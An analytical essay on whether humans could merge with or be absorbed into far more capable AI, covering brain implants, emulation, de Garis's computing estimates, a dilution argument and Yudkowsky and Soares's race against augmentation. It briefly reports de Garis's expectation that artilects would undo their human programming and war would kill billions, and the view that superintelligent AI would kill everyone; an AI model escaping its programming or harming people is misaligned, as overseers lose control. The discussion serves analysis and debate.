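# Whether humans could merge with, or be absorbed into, far more capable AI

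## What merging with an AI could mean, and the case that it is impossible

Merging with an AI would mean joining a person's mind and an AI into one system. In a merger, strictly defined, the person's mind still does some of the thinking, and the system would behave differently without it. Two related ideas are often called merging too. Absorption means taking a person's mind, or information from it, into a much larger mind, where the person may or may not go on thinking. Augmentation means raising a person's own mental ability with a device, a drug, a gene or added tissue, and it need not involve an AI.

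Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 essay that people in Silicon Valley were guessing at dates for the merger, mostly between 2025 and 2075 (quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For*, 2026). By late 2026, the idea has prominent advocates with companies and money behind them, as well as opponents who think that it cannot work or that nobody would survive it.

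One of the advocates is D. Scott Phoenix, who founded the AI company Vicarious, sold it to Alphabet in 2022 and is now a venture capitalist. In April 2026 he gave a TED talk in Vancouver, *Why humans should merge with AI*, based on an analogy with evolution. According to Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), a machine-made summary of the talk, bacteria that had evolved photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen about two billion years ago and caused a mass extinction. The same crisis led to a merger of cells, which gave complex cells their mitochondria, the parts that supply their energy. This is presumably the source of Phoenix's slogan that people need to "eat the AI". Phoenix counts the merger as one of several major transitions in which separate things stop competing and build a new whole, as when molecules became cells, cells became bodies and individuals became societies.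 He thinks humans and AI are next, and that an AI that stays separate gets smarter, faster and cheaper every week until it is a replacement for people.

He expects people to accept brain chips because of competition. He told the audience that a colleague will get one first, and that you will hold out for a while, as you did with the smartphone, and then give in. In an interview for *Silicon Valley Wants to Put a Chip in Your Brain* (McHugh, 2026), he said he does not expect people to be able to control a "God brain", though they might "humanize it". He acknowledges that a merger can go wrong, and gives the example of cancer, where a cell stops acting as part of the body.

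Other advocates point to brain implants. Noland Arbaugh, the subject of a LIFE magazine cover story, has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. Vance, in *The Merge*, calls Arbaugh "the closest thing we have to a cyborg" and presents the implant as the start of a new era. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reports that Musk wants such chips to help people keep pace with superintelligent AI. Olson also reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on building such AI, wants to put off having children until implants can augment the children's intelligence.

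Opponents of merging disagree about what is wrong with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, answer "No" to the title question of *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yet they favour augmentation and grant that keeping pace is possible in principle. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, argues in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* that a successful merger would itself be the extinction of the human species. Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, told McHugh that the logic of merging to survive struck her as "very twisted". She was objecting to the reasons for merging, and a person could agree with her while thinking the technology entirely feasible.

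### What would be joined to what

Part of the trouble is that "merging" covers proposals with very little in common. They are easier to compare in order of closeness.

In the loosest sense of merging, a person uses an AI as a tool through a screen, a keyboard or a voice, relying on the eyes, ears and hands they already have. Some advocates count this as a beginning. Musk argued in a 2024 interview that a phone already makes its owner a cyborg, with a "tertiary compute layer" on top of the brain, according to Muskwiki, an online digest of his statements. Altman has gone further and listed close friendship with a chatbot among the forms a merge could take. Torres agrees that people form intimate relationships with AI systems but denies that this means they have merged with them.

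A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. A BCI implanted inside the skull connects particular neurons to a computer, and any AI involved runs on the computer. In Arbaugh's case, a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement, and the device turns the signals it picks up there into cursor movements.

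The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts that at some point in the 2030s, microscopic devices will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, to simulated neurons in the cloud. The prediction appears in his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in a passage that Znews published in Vietnamese as *Điều gì xảy ra khi bộ não con người được mở rộng*. He estimates that a whole brain performs about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second or less. An interface would not have to handle all of them, because many happen at deeper levels and some, such as those that control digestion, have nothing to do with thought. He thinks millions to tens of millions of simultaneous connections would be enough. In September 2026 Kurzweil joined Subsense, a start-up that hopes to get its devices into the brain as nanoparticles that people snort, according to Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil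 is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026).

The next kind of proposal, which Kurzweil's simulated neurons come close to, is to add or replace brain tissue. The new material, living or artificial, does part of the thinking instead of passing messages to something that does. It is joined to the person's remaining neurons, which may become fewer over time. *How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes an implant that grows with each upgrade until most of the person's consciousness comes from it. The essay argues that the resulting mind is continuous with the original because the change is gradual. It also describes a worse version, in which the new part starts like a quiet voice in the head, becomes louder and finally takes over the whole mind. A surgeon could remove the implant early on, but later there might be too little of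 the person outside it for removal to be an option.

In brain emulation, a computer model would take the place of the living brain. The model would reproduce the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does, so merging with an AI would mean joining two pieces of software. Torres's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, in The Nation, reports that Altman called this the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, said he would love it, and signed up with a company named Nectome in the hope of having his brain digitally copied after his death.

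Torres also expects that emulated people would not stay separate for long. They could share memories and character traits as easily as files, and the boundaries between them would break down until they formed a single hive mind. This would be absorption, the closest form of merging. The Foundation for American Innovation commentary finds many examples in fiction, including Greg Egan's story "Closer", in which two lovers swap bodies, map their brains onto each other and end as one digital being. The lovers are equals, but the AI considered here would be far larger than the person. It might take up only some information from the person's mind, without that mind continuing to work inside it.

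### The argument in five premises

No single author defends the whole case that merging is impossible. This section reconstructs it from arguments by several people, some of whom would reject parts of it, and states most of the premises more bluntly than they do.

1. Gap premise: AI will exceed unaided humans by a very large margin.
2. Pace premise: human abilities cannot rise fast enough to keep up with AI.
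3. Interface premise: no link between brain and machine can carry, or let the brain use, enough information to make them one mind.
4. Contribution premise: a part far weaker than the rest adds nothing to a system, which will end up bypassing or dropping it.
5. Survival premise: any change large enough to close the gap would end the person who underwent it.

Therefore, no person can be part of an intelligence far above the human level.

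The capability gap is the difference in what two minds can do. It differs from a gap in computing power, since a machine with a thousand times the hardware might be able to do only slightly more, or enormously more. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a person whose implant lets them download experiences from the internet and control ten computers at once. This would hardly matter, they write, if an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster while controlling a million computers. They also provide the pace premise, comparing augmented humans to horses fitted with machinery in the hope of matching the first mass-market cars.

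The interface premise requires a unit of measurement, the bit. One bit is the amount of information that settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose someone has picked a square on a chessboard at random and you want to know which. You can ask whether it is in the left half, then whether it is in the upper half of what remains, and so on. Each answer halves the possibilities, from 64 to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. That takes six questions, so the choice carries six bits.

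An information rate is the number of bits that a channel or a person conveys per second. Someone who points to a random square on a grid of 64 every two seconds conveys three bits per second. The rate would be lower if the squares were predictable, because an answer you could have guessed tells you less. If that person points for eight hours and rests for sixteen, the average over the day is one bit per second. Musk complains that human output, averaged over a day, is lower than that. He said in the 2024 interview that, to a fast AI, talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree". According to Muskwiki, his long-term purpose for Neuralink is to widen this channel.

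The premise covers both how much a link can carry and what the brain can use, and Yudkowsky and Soares mainly emphasize the second. Screens already deliver information to the brain, and the visual system is good at taking it in. To improve on reading, a device would have to fit new knowledge to the thoughts, unspoken beliefs and skills a person already has, rather than just put data in the brain. Scientists are still far from decoding what Yudkowsky and Soares call the "data format" of thought.

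The clearest source for the contribution premise is the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose June 2024 remarks appear in Benzinga's *Elon Musk's Neuralink incredible technology can make humans superhuman, says AI expert*. He argued that a joint system is worth having only if the human and the AI each contribute something. At first both would, and the person would become "superhuman" in various ways. But once the person is no longer smarter or more creative than the machine, he said, "the system finds me as a biological bottleneck".

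The survival premise is about the individual, so it is separate from Torres's claim that uploaded people would be a new species. A species might end because every one of its members had changed into something else and lived on. A person's survival is usually described in terms of psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits linking a person at one time to a person at another. The LessWrong essay relies on something like this when it says that a slow enough change preserves the person. Someone who holds the survival premise must reply either that the chain would break or that an unbroken chain is not enough.

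Together, the premises form a dilemma. If AI becomes far more capable than people, a person might join it either by first rising to something like its level or by joining as an ordinary human. The pace premise (rising would take too long) and the survival premise (whoever reached that level would be somebody else) each block the first route. The interface premise (there would be no adequate link) and the contribution premise (the human part would have nothing to do) each block the second. The argument can therefore lose one premise on each side and still block both routes, but what it proves depends on which premises remain.

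### Three different conclusions

"Humans cannot merge with AI" might mean that merging is physically impossible, so that no technology could ever achieve it. Of the five premises, only the interface premise could support this claim, and only if it states a permanent limit on linking brains to machines rather than a limit of current technology. The gap premise is unnecessary because such a limit would apply however capable the machine was. The contribution premise rules out joining only while the human mind is far weaker than the AI, so it does not rule out raising that mind's capability first. Even a permanent limit on interfaces would not rule out merging through emulation, because an emulation has no brain to connect. The physical conclusion therefore also requires that emulation be impossible, which is not among the five premises.

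A weaker reading is that merging is possible, but it would come too late or merged humans would lose out to AI alone. The claim that it would come too late depends on the gap and pace premises. The claim that merged humans would lose out depends on the gap and contribution premises, and it could hold even if the technology arrived on time, because a system slowed down by its human part would be at a disadvantage against one without it. A milder interface premise, that no good link will exist soon, can also support this reading. Yudkowsky and Soares hold this weaker view. They are forecasting what will happen if nobody restrains AI progress, and they want governments to halt AI research, so the timetable behind the pace premise depends partly on what people decide to do.

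On the last reading, merging can be done, and perhaps done in time, but the person does not survive it. This argument needs the survival premise and the gap premise, but not the pace, interface or contribution premises. The gap premise determines how large the change has to be. If AI were only a little better than people, a small and harmless improvement might be enough to catch up. The conclusion is of interest only if the engineering succeeds, so evidence that the engineering will fail does not support it. A success would not refute it either, because a larger mind could have all of a person's memories and answer to their name, and it would still be an open question whether the person had survived.

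## De Garis's calculation of how far machines could exceed a brain

Hugo de Garis is a computer scientist who spent years trying to build artificial brains. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper, he calculated that a machine small enough to hold in one hand could process information 10<sup>24</sup> times as fast as a human brain, and a machine the size of an asteroid 10<sup>36</sup> times as fast. He calls such a machine an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. He expects people to split into "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who want to stop them, and he predicts that the war between them will kill billions. A third group, the "Cyborgs", hope to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains, which would at least begin as a merger of human and machine.

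The calculation starts with the brain. De Garis takes 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each with connections (synapses) to about 10<sup>4</sup> others, and assumes that a synapse signals at no more than about 10 bits per second:

10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> × 10 = 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second.

De Garis estimates the machine's speed by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, until a single atom stores one bit, which he expected by about 2020. A hand-held object would then store about 10<sup>24</sup> bits. If an atom can switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond (10<sup>-15</sup> seconds), it can switch 10<sup>15</sup> times a second. The whole object could then make 10<sup>39</sup> switches a second, although de Garis writes "roughly" 10<sup>40</sup>. A somewhat heavier object would make up the factor of ten. Seth Lloyd, in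 *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, counts about 10<sup>25</sup> atomic nuclei in a kilogram of ordinary matter and reaches 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second by the same multiplication. De Garis's figure for the asteroid is 10<sup>52</sup>, which at Lloyd's rate would require 10<sup>12</sup> kilograms, a rock about a kilometre across.

### The dilution argument

In the 2008 paper, the Terrans see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect. De Garis (2001) makes the case in his own voice in *The Artilect War*, an earlier book-length text with the same title. He compares the 10<sup>40</sup> atoms of an asteroid-sized artilect with a person's "pitiful" 10<sup>10</sup> neurons. He argues that someone who grew into such an artilect component by component would end up "negligibly different" from one built from scratch. He thinks the same would happen to a person whose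 brain had been scanned into a computer, once the computer started to expand. He allows for a transition phase in which artilects are not yet far above people, and the human and artificial parts of a cyborg might contribute about equally.

De Garis was explaining why he had not given the Cyborgs a side of their own in his war. He was not trying to show that merging is impossible, but his numbers suggest an argument for that conclusion, which can be called the dilution argument:

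1. A brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second and the hand-held machine 10<sup>40</sup>.
2. If the two are joined, the brain's share of the computation is 10<sup>16</sup> / (10<sup>40</sup> + 10<sup>16</sup>), or about 10<sup>-24</sup>.
3. A part that does so little of the computation makes no real difference to what the whole does.
4. So the person is not a working part of the whole, and no merger has taken place.

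De Garis's calculation gives a numerical argument for the contribution premise. If each atom of the machine switches 10<sup>15</sup> times per second, ten atoms do as much processing as the entire brain.

However, the share depends on what one counts. Dividing 10<sup>10</sup> neurons by 10<sup>40</sup> atoms gives 10<sup>-30</sup>, but this compares whole cells with single atoms. A brain weighs a little over a kilogram, so it has at least as many atoms as the hand-held machine. By weight, the person's brain would make up about half of the cyborg's brain. The share is tiny only if one counts operations, so the argument works only if there is some reason to think that operations are what matter.

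### How good the inputs are

The forecast of one bit per atom by 2020 failed. Commercial memory chips still use many atoms per bit. Lloyd had warned that Moore's law is "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", so it was not guaranteed to continue on schedule. He also pointed out that experimental quantum computers already stored bits on individual atoms, so the laws of physics don't rule out a machine that stores one bit per atom. The failure is therefore evidence against de Garis's timetable, but it doesn't settle how far machines could eventually exceed a brain.

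Lloyd shows that physics limits a system with energy *E* to 2*E*/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Converting a kilogram of matter entirely into energy would release about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, which allows 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. A computer running at that limit would look like a thermonuclear explosion. De Garis's figure of 10<sup>40</sup> is tens of billions of times lower and would not require such extreme conditions.

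Heat is a more serious obstacle. According to a principle named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. A machine that erased 10<sup>40</sup> bits a second would give off 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> watts, more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis addresses this problem with reversible computing, which never erases information. He writes that it generates no heat and so removes any limit on size. Lloyd accepts that computing need not generate heat in principle, but real machines make errors, and getting rid of an error releases the same *kT* ln 2 of heat. If one operation in ten billion went wrong, the hand-held machine would have to shed about three gigawatts, roughly the output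 of three large nuclear reactors. To run no hotter than a laptop, it could make only about one error in 10<sup>18</sup> operations.

Distance is a further problem for the asteroid. Light takes about three microseconds to cross a kilometre, and in that time every atom could switch three billion times. Nearly all of the computation would therefore have to proceed without information from the other side. The asteroid might be more like a civilisation than a single mind, and people are already tiny parts of civilisations.

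The estimate for the brain is uncertain too. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He measured computation in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetical operation on numbers written in a form of scientific notation. He found it plausible that 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He thought 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> would be needed. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup>, with the caution that brains do not do this kind of arithmetic, so any figure requires converting what they do into FLOP. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*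 (2025) gives much higher estimates, up to 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> by one method and 6.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> by another.

The estimates in this range differ over what to count as an operation, so more data on the brain would not by itself settle the figure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10<sup>16</sup>, in the middle of a range from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, and notes that the question "has no canonical answer". The figure rises if one counts the processing in a neuron's branches as well as its firing, and rises again if one includes slower chemical signals. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), the simplest neuron model that produces spikes takes as few as 4 operations per millisecond of simulated time, while one that tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane can take over a thousand. For 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, the total ranges from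 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> to more than 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, not counting synapses. A single FLOP also consists of many bit flips, so comparing a brain measured in FLOP with a machine measured in bit flips exaggerates the machine's lead.

In de Garis's example, the human share stays tiny despite this uncertainty. Even if the brain needed 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, its share would be 10<sup>-19</sup>. The uncertainty matters much more for machines that exist. Carlsmith lists the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. A person joined to Fugaku would do about 1/400 of the computing if a brain is equivalent to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, a fifth if it is equivalent to 10<sup>17</sup>, and more than nine-tenths if it is equivalent to 6.2 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

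### From computing power to ability

De Garis does not think computing power is enough. In 2008 he observed that the top supercomputers were already close to his figure for the brain and "far from being intelligent by human standards". He thought the missing piece was knowledge of how brains use their circuits, which he expected neuroscience to supply. In the 2001 text, he hopes for a theory that will explain from its circuits why Einstein's brain was so much smarter than most. A count of operations could not explain this, because Einstein did not have a thousand times as many neurons as his colleagues.

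If the software problem is solved, the gain in ability from 10<sup>24</sup> times more computing power depends on how the two are related. If the relation is linear, ability is also 10<sup>24</sup> times greater. Under a power law, ability grows as computing power raised to a fixed exponent. An exponent of 0.05 gives an advantage of (10<sup>24</sup>)<sup>0.05</sup> = 10<sup>1.2</sup>, or about 16 times. If ability grows as the base-10 logarithm of computing power, the machine scores 40 and the brain 16, so the machine is 2.5 times as able.

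The same formulas can compare a human brain with a mouse's. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* puts the human brain four orders of magnitude above the mouse's. On de Garis's scale, that would put the mouse at 10<sup>12</sup>.

| Assumed relation | Hand-held machine to human | Asteroid to human | Human to mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>36</sup> | 10,000 |
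| Power law, exponent 0.05 | 16 | 63 | 1.6 |
| Logarithmic | 2.5 | 3.25 | 1.33 |

The last column makes the lower rows less reassuring. If a person is only 1.6 times as able as a mouse, we cannot tell what a machine 16 times as able as a person could do.

The linear relation has the least support of the three. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 post, Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of what goes into training and running it, mainly computing power and data. He was drawing on scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how a model's performance improves with more computation and data. The exponent of 0.05 is only an illustration. Early scaling laws for language models had exponents of about that size, but they described the fall in a model's error at predicting text, and cutting that error to a sixteenth is not the same as becoming 16 times as able.

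Newer work measures ability more directly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Across about four orders of magnitude of training computation, the logarithm of the horizon rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computation, as a power law predicts, with a slight bend towards diminishing returns. The data come from only two sets of models, and the paper does not treat them as decisive.

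That result is compatible with Altman's claim, though the two may seem to conflict. The same data follow a power law if ability means the horizon itself, and a logarithmic relation if it means the number of times the horizon has doubled. No experiment can determine whether going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks makes a system twice as able or one step more able, because the answer depends on which scale is chosen.

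The logarithmic ratio is also flawed, because it changes with the unit of time. In operations per year instead of per second, the brain scores 23.5 and the machine 47.5, so the machine's advantage falls from 2.5 times to about 2, although neither the brain nor the machine has changed. A logarithmic scale supports claims about differences, such as "24 tenfold steps", but the value of each step has to be established separately.

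These steps can be interpreted by comparing them with progress in software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts AI models on a common scale of capability and estimates how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level. Its central estimates are reductions by a factor of 4 to 20 each year, depending on which family of Meta's LLaMA models serves as the baseline. At those rates, 10<sup>24</sup> times the computing power equals about 18 to 40 years of better algorithms. That would be a vast lead, though perhaps not the one de Garis has in mind when he compares an artilect talking to a human with a human talking to a rock. The comparison with software is very rough because it extrapolates a trend from a few orders of magnitude to 24, and the benefit of extra computation differs between LLaMA families.

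Even a modest ratio could reflect a harmful gap. In the same post, Altman claimed that the social and economic value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence increases linearly. If he is right, a machine 2.5 times as able on a logarithmic scale could still leave people with very little to sell.

### What a ratio leaves out

These numbers don't measure how much of a larger mind's thinking a person could understand. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. A machine might need an enormous search to find the two prime factors of a very long number, but anyone can confirm the result by multiplying them. A person could follow some of a vastly larger mind's conclusions in this way, even if they could never have reached them. Other conclusions might have no short explanation. The proportion of each kind depends on the subject and can't be worked out from the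 ratio of computing speeds.

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) goes further and rejects the idea of a ratio altogether. He considers intelligence to be many kinds of thinking rather than one quantity, and the phrase "smarter than humans" to be meaningless. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, and nobody knows how to rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly expects AI to think in new and alien ways and outperform people in many respects, but he thinks no single entity will do everything better than a person, because engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once.

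Kelly's objection works well against the claim that artilects would be 10<sup>24</sup> times as intelligent as people, since nobody has said what quantity that would be a multiple of. It gives less reason to think humans would keep a place, because a system can be better than a person in every dimension even if there is no common unit for adding the dimensions up. Trade-offs are most necessary when resources are fixed, and a machine with 10<sup>24</sup> times a brain's computing power could run a separate specialist for each kind of thinking. Kelly remarks that machines as a class already beat people at physical feats, although no single machine beats an average person at all of them, but a very large AI could contain the whole class.

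Kelly's picture is also dated, because general-purpose AI models are now good at far more things at once than he expected. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places models on a single capability scale, which would be of little use if their abilities did not tend to rise together. Kelly is more convincing when he argues that thinking is not always the bottleneck. He writes that physicists who were 1,000 times smarter would still learn nothing new without a collider, and that experiments on living cells can go no faster than the cells do. In such work, most of the extra computing power would sit idle until the results came in.

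### Share of the computation and share of the control

Even if ability does follow computing power closely, the dilution argument does not hold as a general rule, because a part that does a tiny share of the computation can still have a real effect on what the whole does. For example, a person might pick one of 1,024 goals for the hand-held machine, which conveys ten bits. The machine then works on the goal for a day and performs about 10<sup>45</sup> operations. A large part of those operations would have been different if the person had picked another goal, so by that measure the person has a great deal of control while doing practically none of the work.

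The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about four-fifths of a person's neurons, but people with damage to it mainly have trouble with movement and coordination, and they still know what they want.

Altman is counting on this kind of control. He calls artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle complex problems at a human level in many fields, "the biggest lever ever on human willfulness". He writes that by 2035 anyone should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone in 2025 had together. That person would do about one part in eight billion of the thinking, and Altman sees this as giving individuals more power than ever.

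But a short instruction gives control only while the system follows it, and De Garis doubts that artilects would. He thinks engineers will have to evolve them by trying random variations and keeping what works, so nobody will be able to predict their behaviour, and a smart enough artilect could undo its human programming. Even an obedient system makes part of the decision. Ten bits can pick one goal from a list of 1,024, but someone has to write the list and work out what the chosen goal means in practice. If the machine does both, the person may not be able to see how the options differ.

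The dilution argument is also more persuasive without the talk of shares. On de Garis's figures, the hand-held machine has room for 10<sup>24</sup> brains' worth of computation. Given the right software, it could do whatever the human part was doing with a negligible fraction of its capacity. The problem would then be that the human part is replaceable, which is closer to what Yampolskiy meant by a biological bottleneck. However, while a machine could predict its owner's choices and act on the predictions, it would have a reason to do so only if it already took those choices as its guide. In that case, the owner's wishes would still matter even after their thinking had become redundant.

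A person can direct a system without being part of it, as a taxi passenger chooses the destination but does none of the driving. In a merger, the person's mind has to do some of the thinking, so their judgements must feed into the machine's reasoning while it is under way, and its results must feed back into theirs. The difference in speed makes that awkward. In the second or so a person needs to answer a simple question, each atom of de Garis's machine could switch 10<sup>15</sup> times. The machine could wait, or it could do other work and consult the person only about questions worth the delay. The less often it consults them, the more they resemble the taxi passenger. People who want to merge in order to stay in charge might be content with that, but an AI that reliably did what they asked would give them the same control without a merger.

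## Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that augmented people could not keep pace

De Garis calculated how large the gap between people and machines could become, but not how long people would have to close it. Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on timing, and on the website of If Anyone Builds It they compare augmented people with "cyborg horses" made with the technology of 1908, the year the Model T went on sale. They accept that a cyborg horse could in principle keep up with the fastest racing car. But they argue that nobody could have built one before racing cars existed, or at around the same time, even with a head start of two to twenty years over the first mass-market car. Presumably a cyborg horse would be harder to build because its machinery would have to work with muscles and nerves that nobody designed, while the parts of a car only have to work with each other.

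Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that augmented people could not keep pace is about which technology comes first, and it applies only to what they call "unrestrained AI progress". In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they say they want augmentation because researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might be able to solve the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI that reliably has the goals its makers intended. These researchers would not need minds millions of times larger, but they would need years or decades, so Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI companies have to shut down first.

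The horse analogy works better against augmentation than against merging. People in 1908 did not have to outrun the Model T, because they could get in and drive it. If the machinery joined to a person is itself the latest AI, it improves whenever AI improves, so there is no separate technology that has to keep up. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a Model T needed a driver and a superintelligence does not. That may well be right, but it depends on the premise that the person would have nothing to contribute, not on the premise that augmented people could not keep pace.

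Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason to think the link itself would arrive late. A footnote in *If Anyone Builds It* raises the possibility that if neuroscientists began to decode the format in which the brain stores knowledge, a partial understanding of it would give AI researchers ideas before the biologists could finish. An AI researcher can try a rough idea on a computer and discard it if it fails, while a surgeon who wants to write knowledge into a living brain has to get the details right. It is less clear how much this matters in 2026, because AI has come a long way without anyone decoding the brain, and its developers may have little left to gain from learning how the brain stores knowledge.

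### A model of the race

The outcome of the race depends on how fast each side improves and on whether its improvement speeds up. Let one step be the gain in ability from ten times as much effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware by 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms, and round the result down from 11.25. If ability is the logarithm of computing power, as Altman suggested, then

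log<sub>10</sub>(*C*<sub>0</sub> × 10<sup>*t*</sup>) = log<sub>10</sub> *C*<sub>0</sub> + *t*,

where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the effective compute at the start and *t* is the time in years. Exponential growth in computing power becomes a straight line in ability, at one step per year.

The line bends upwards if more capable AI does AI research faster. As an illustration, suppose that every step of AI's lead over today's people adds a fifth of a step per year to its rate of progress. The lead *A* then follows

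d*A*/d*t* = 1 + *A*/5, so *A*(*t*) = 5(*e*<sup>*t*/5</sup> − 1).

This comparison starts when AI is level with an unaugmented person, and it gives people three possible paths. Slow augmentation adds a fifth of a step per year, fast augmentation adds two steps per year, and delayed augmentation matches the fast rate but begins ten years late. The human rates and the strength of the feedback are all invented. The table shows the number of steps above today's human level.

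| Year | AI, steady | AI, accelerating | People, slow | People, fast | People, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8.6 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 268 | 4 | 40 | 20 |

Slow augmentation cannot keep pace with either steady or accelerating AI. Logarithmic returns are therefore not enough by themselves for augmented people to keep up, because steady AI progress is still faster than slow augmentation. Fast augmentation stays ahead of steady AI permanently, and even if delayed, it draws level in year 20. Against accelerating AI, fast augmentation leads for a little over six years and then falls behind permanently, while delayed augmentation never catches up.

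If the feedback were stronger, so that the rate of progress grew with the square of (1 + *A*/5), AI's lead would become infinite in year 5. This is called hyperbolic growth, and Genewein and colleagues point out that real systems meet some obstacle long before infinity.

Augmented people might also do research on augmentation, which would speed up their own improvement. But they would be at least as likely to do AI research, and new AI designs can be tested without clinical trials.

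As with de Garis's ratios, the size of a lead depends on the choice of scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. The 268 in the table should be read only as "far ahead". A different scale would not change who is ahead on a given date, as long as it ranked abilities in the same order and applied to both people and AI.

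### Whether AI progress is accelerating

The best direct test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted later results. Three of the measures showed a clear acceleration. The fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. The best fit for the other three was a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, two to three times steeper. That looks more like a single increase in the rate of progress than like AI research continually speeding itself up, but several curves that keep accelerating fitted almost as well. The three measures also lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and training is easier.

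Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when AI research done by AI would keep accelerating without new chips or new human researchers. In his model, AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks and also get more research out of each unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still do limit progress, and if only the range of tasks grows, a fixed stock of chips has to be divided among more and more tasks.

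A doubling of cumulative research has to more than double both the range of tasks and efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 doublings for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, which is just above the threshold of one. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, ranging from 0% of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of those gains differ by a factor of ten.

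Forecasters were more doubtful in a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They gave an 18% chance that AI would soon make six years of progress in two, even if it outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Accelerating AI progress is therefore a real possibility, but not a certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares do not strictly need it, because their argument also holds if AI improves steadily and augmentation is slow enough.

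### How fast augmentation is moving

There are hardly any data on human augmentation, so no one has plotted a curve to compare with those for AI. Implants let paralysed people move a cursor, but this is little evidence about whether they could make a healthy person smarter. The reading list in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, has seven works on changing the genes that children are born with and only two on augmenting adults, one of which speculates about brain-computer interfaces. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares the options in a table, but repeatedly warns that the numbers are made up.

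Genetics attracts the most interest from investors. Vesoulis reports in *Unnatural Selection* that technologists worried about AI are funding start-ups that screen embryos, mainly to prevent disease but also for traits such as intelligence, and that scientists dispute whether the screening is valid. Even if it works perfectly, the children will take years to grow up.

AI could shorten the research needed to augment people genetically, but not the time the children take to grow up. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) reports experts' judgments of two optimistic ceilings, a speed-up of about 100 times for the thinking in biomedical research and about 25 times for the physical work. If a genetic method needed ten years of thinking and ten years of laboratory work, those speed-ups would cut the research from twenty years to six months.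 If the first children then took twenty years to become researchers, the whole project would shrink from 40 years to 20.5, which is less than twice as fast.

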